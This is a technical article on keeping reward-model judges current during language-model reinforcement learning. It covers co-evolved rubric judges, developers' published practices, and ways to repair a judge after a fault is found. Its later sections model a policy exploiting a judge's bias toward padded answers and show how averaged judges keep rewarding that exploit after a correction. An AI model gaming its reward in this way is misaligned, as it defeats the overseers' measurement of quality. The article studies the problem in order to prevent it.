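A judge may not need to learn if another model keeps rewriting its instructions. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reports good results with a frozen judge of only 0.6 billion parameters. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, describe the method in more detail and use a judge of 1.7 billion parameters by default.

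A model with 8 billion parameters is both the policy and the writer of the criteria. For each question, it writes three or four weighted criteria, and the small judge scores answers against them. To train the criteria writer, the program compares a current answer with one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. The reward for the criteria increases with how far the judge scores the current answer above the old one.

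Training made the criteria more specific. For one geometry problem, 80% of the weight went to a criterion that gave the expected answer, a maximum area of 144. A small judge can check for that number even if it can't solve the problem. But if the criteria writer gets the answer wrong, the frozen judge will reward that error every time, so the expected answer acts as a pseudo-label.

The standard therefore still changes, even though the model that applies it is frozen. The table shows how much the changing standard contributed to the policy's average score on twelve benchmarks.

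| Source of the reward | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| Criteria updated along with the policy | 69.3% |
| Criteria writer trained first, then frozen | 68.0% to 68.3% |
| Criteria from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model | 67.5% |
| Fixed reward model with 8 billion parameters | 59.7% |

Updating the criteria during policy training added about one point over using criteria from a frozen writer. The form of the judge therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether it kept learning, although Li and colleagues attribute the fixed reward model's poor result to its inability to adapt. Accuracy on standard test pairs was also a poor guide to training results, since the fixed reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 and the updated criteria only 46.0%.

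*EvoRubric* (2026) argues that static criteria inevitably cause "policy lag," but in the experiments by Li and colleagues, a longer delay did little harm. They alternated between training the policy and training the criteria writer, switching every 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The policy scored 67.9%, 68.5%, 68.6%, 69.3% and 68.7% respectively, so the slower schedules did at least as well as the fastest, though the differences may be due to chance. With a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, the score is 70.0% in one version of the research and 67.9% in the other, and scores did not rise or fall steadily with judge size.

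### What developers have published

Developers of early chat models kept the judge current by collecting new human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* recounts that in 2022 OpenAI's researchers collected answers from their best current policy, had people compare them, and trained a new reward model on the results. The paper cites Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, for the same practice. Retraining in rounds lets the judge fall thousands of policy steps behind, but the new labels come from people rather than from the policy or the judge.

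The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much faster schedule, with continuous updates based on checkable tasks. Before reinforcement learning, Kimi K2's developers train the model to judge, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

The report's account of these updates mentions neither parameter averaging nor a penalty on the judge. Technical reports often omit such details, so the developers may have used one or both. They do penalize the policy for departing from its previous version and train it on selected high-quality examples to prevent forgetting. If the policy and the judge share parameters, both measures also limit how much the judge changes.

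The averaged reward models used to train Gemma 3 come from parallel training runs, so they don't show how much lag a developer accepts in practice.

### Repairing a judge after developers find a fault

In these experiments, a judge that was somewhat out of date cost the policy a few points at most. A known fault can cost more because the policy is already exploiting it. Suppose that a judge scores padded answers 1 point higher than plain ones. Developers notice this and add trusted labels, and the online judge now scores padded answers 0.25 points lower. If scores change in proportion to parameters, the bonus for padding in an EMA target n updates later is

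bonus = 1.25 (1 − α)^n − 0.25

| Updates after the correction | EMA, α = 0.04 | EMA, α = 0.01 | Immediate full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.25 |
| 20 | +0.30 | +0.77 | −0.25 |
| 40 | −0.01 | +0.59 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −0.23 | +0.21 | −0.25 |
| 200 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

The target keeps rewarding padding for 39 updates at α = 0.04 and for 160 at α = 0.01. Both periods are more than twice the half-life of the average, because the new penalty is smaller than the old bonus. If the old bonus is b and the new penalty is c, the reward for padding lasts for

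n = ln((b + c)/c) / −ln(1 − α)

updates. When the two are equal, this is exactly one half-life. If the correction only makes the online judge indifferent to padding, c is zero and the target's bonus never disappears completely.

The pressure on the policy to pad its answers may not weaken as the bonus for padding shrinks, because group relative policy optimization rescales the scores within each group. If the answers to a prompt differ only in padding, a bonus of 0.05 produces the same training signal as a bonus of 1. Other differences between the answers reduce this effect, but the policy can still learn to pad heavily from a nearly corrected judge.

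Suppose half of the policy's answers are padded when developers correct the online judge, and each step of rewarded padding raises the odds of a padded answer by 2%. By the time the target stops rewarding padding, 68% of answers are padded at α = 0.04 and 96% at α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, all eight answers are padded in 72% of groups. The corrected judge has no plain answer to reward in those groups, so recovery can take longer than the delay.

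Developers can avoid the delay by copying the online judge into the target once and then resuming the average. This also copies the online judge's current random error at full strength, and at α = 0.01, 37% of that error remains after 100 updates. Any drift that the average was slowing also reaches the policy at once. Before copying, developers should test the online judge on trusted labels for many kinds of answers, since correcting it for padding may have made it less accurate on other kinds.

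A safer option is to pause the policy so that it learns no more padding, train the online judge for another 20 updates, and then copy the average of those 20 versions. Averaging reduces the variance to a twentieth if the versions' errors are independent, and by less if they are correlated.

A penalty slows the online judge itself, so there may be no corrected version to copy. Developers would instead have to remove the penalty on the affected answers, or train a corrected judge without the penalty and use it as the new reference.

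None of these repairs changes what the policy has already learned. If the policy now pads nearly every answer, developers may also have to restart it from a checkpoint saved before the exploit began, as experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest.
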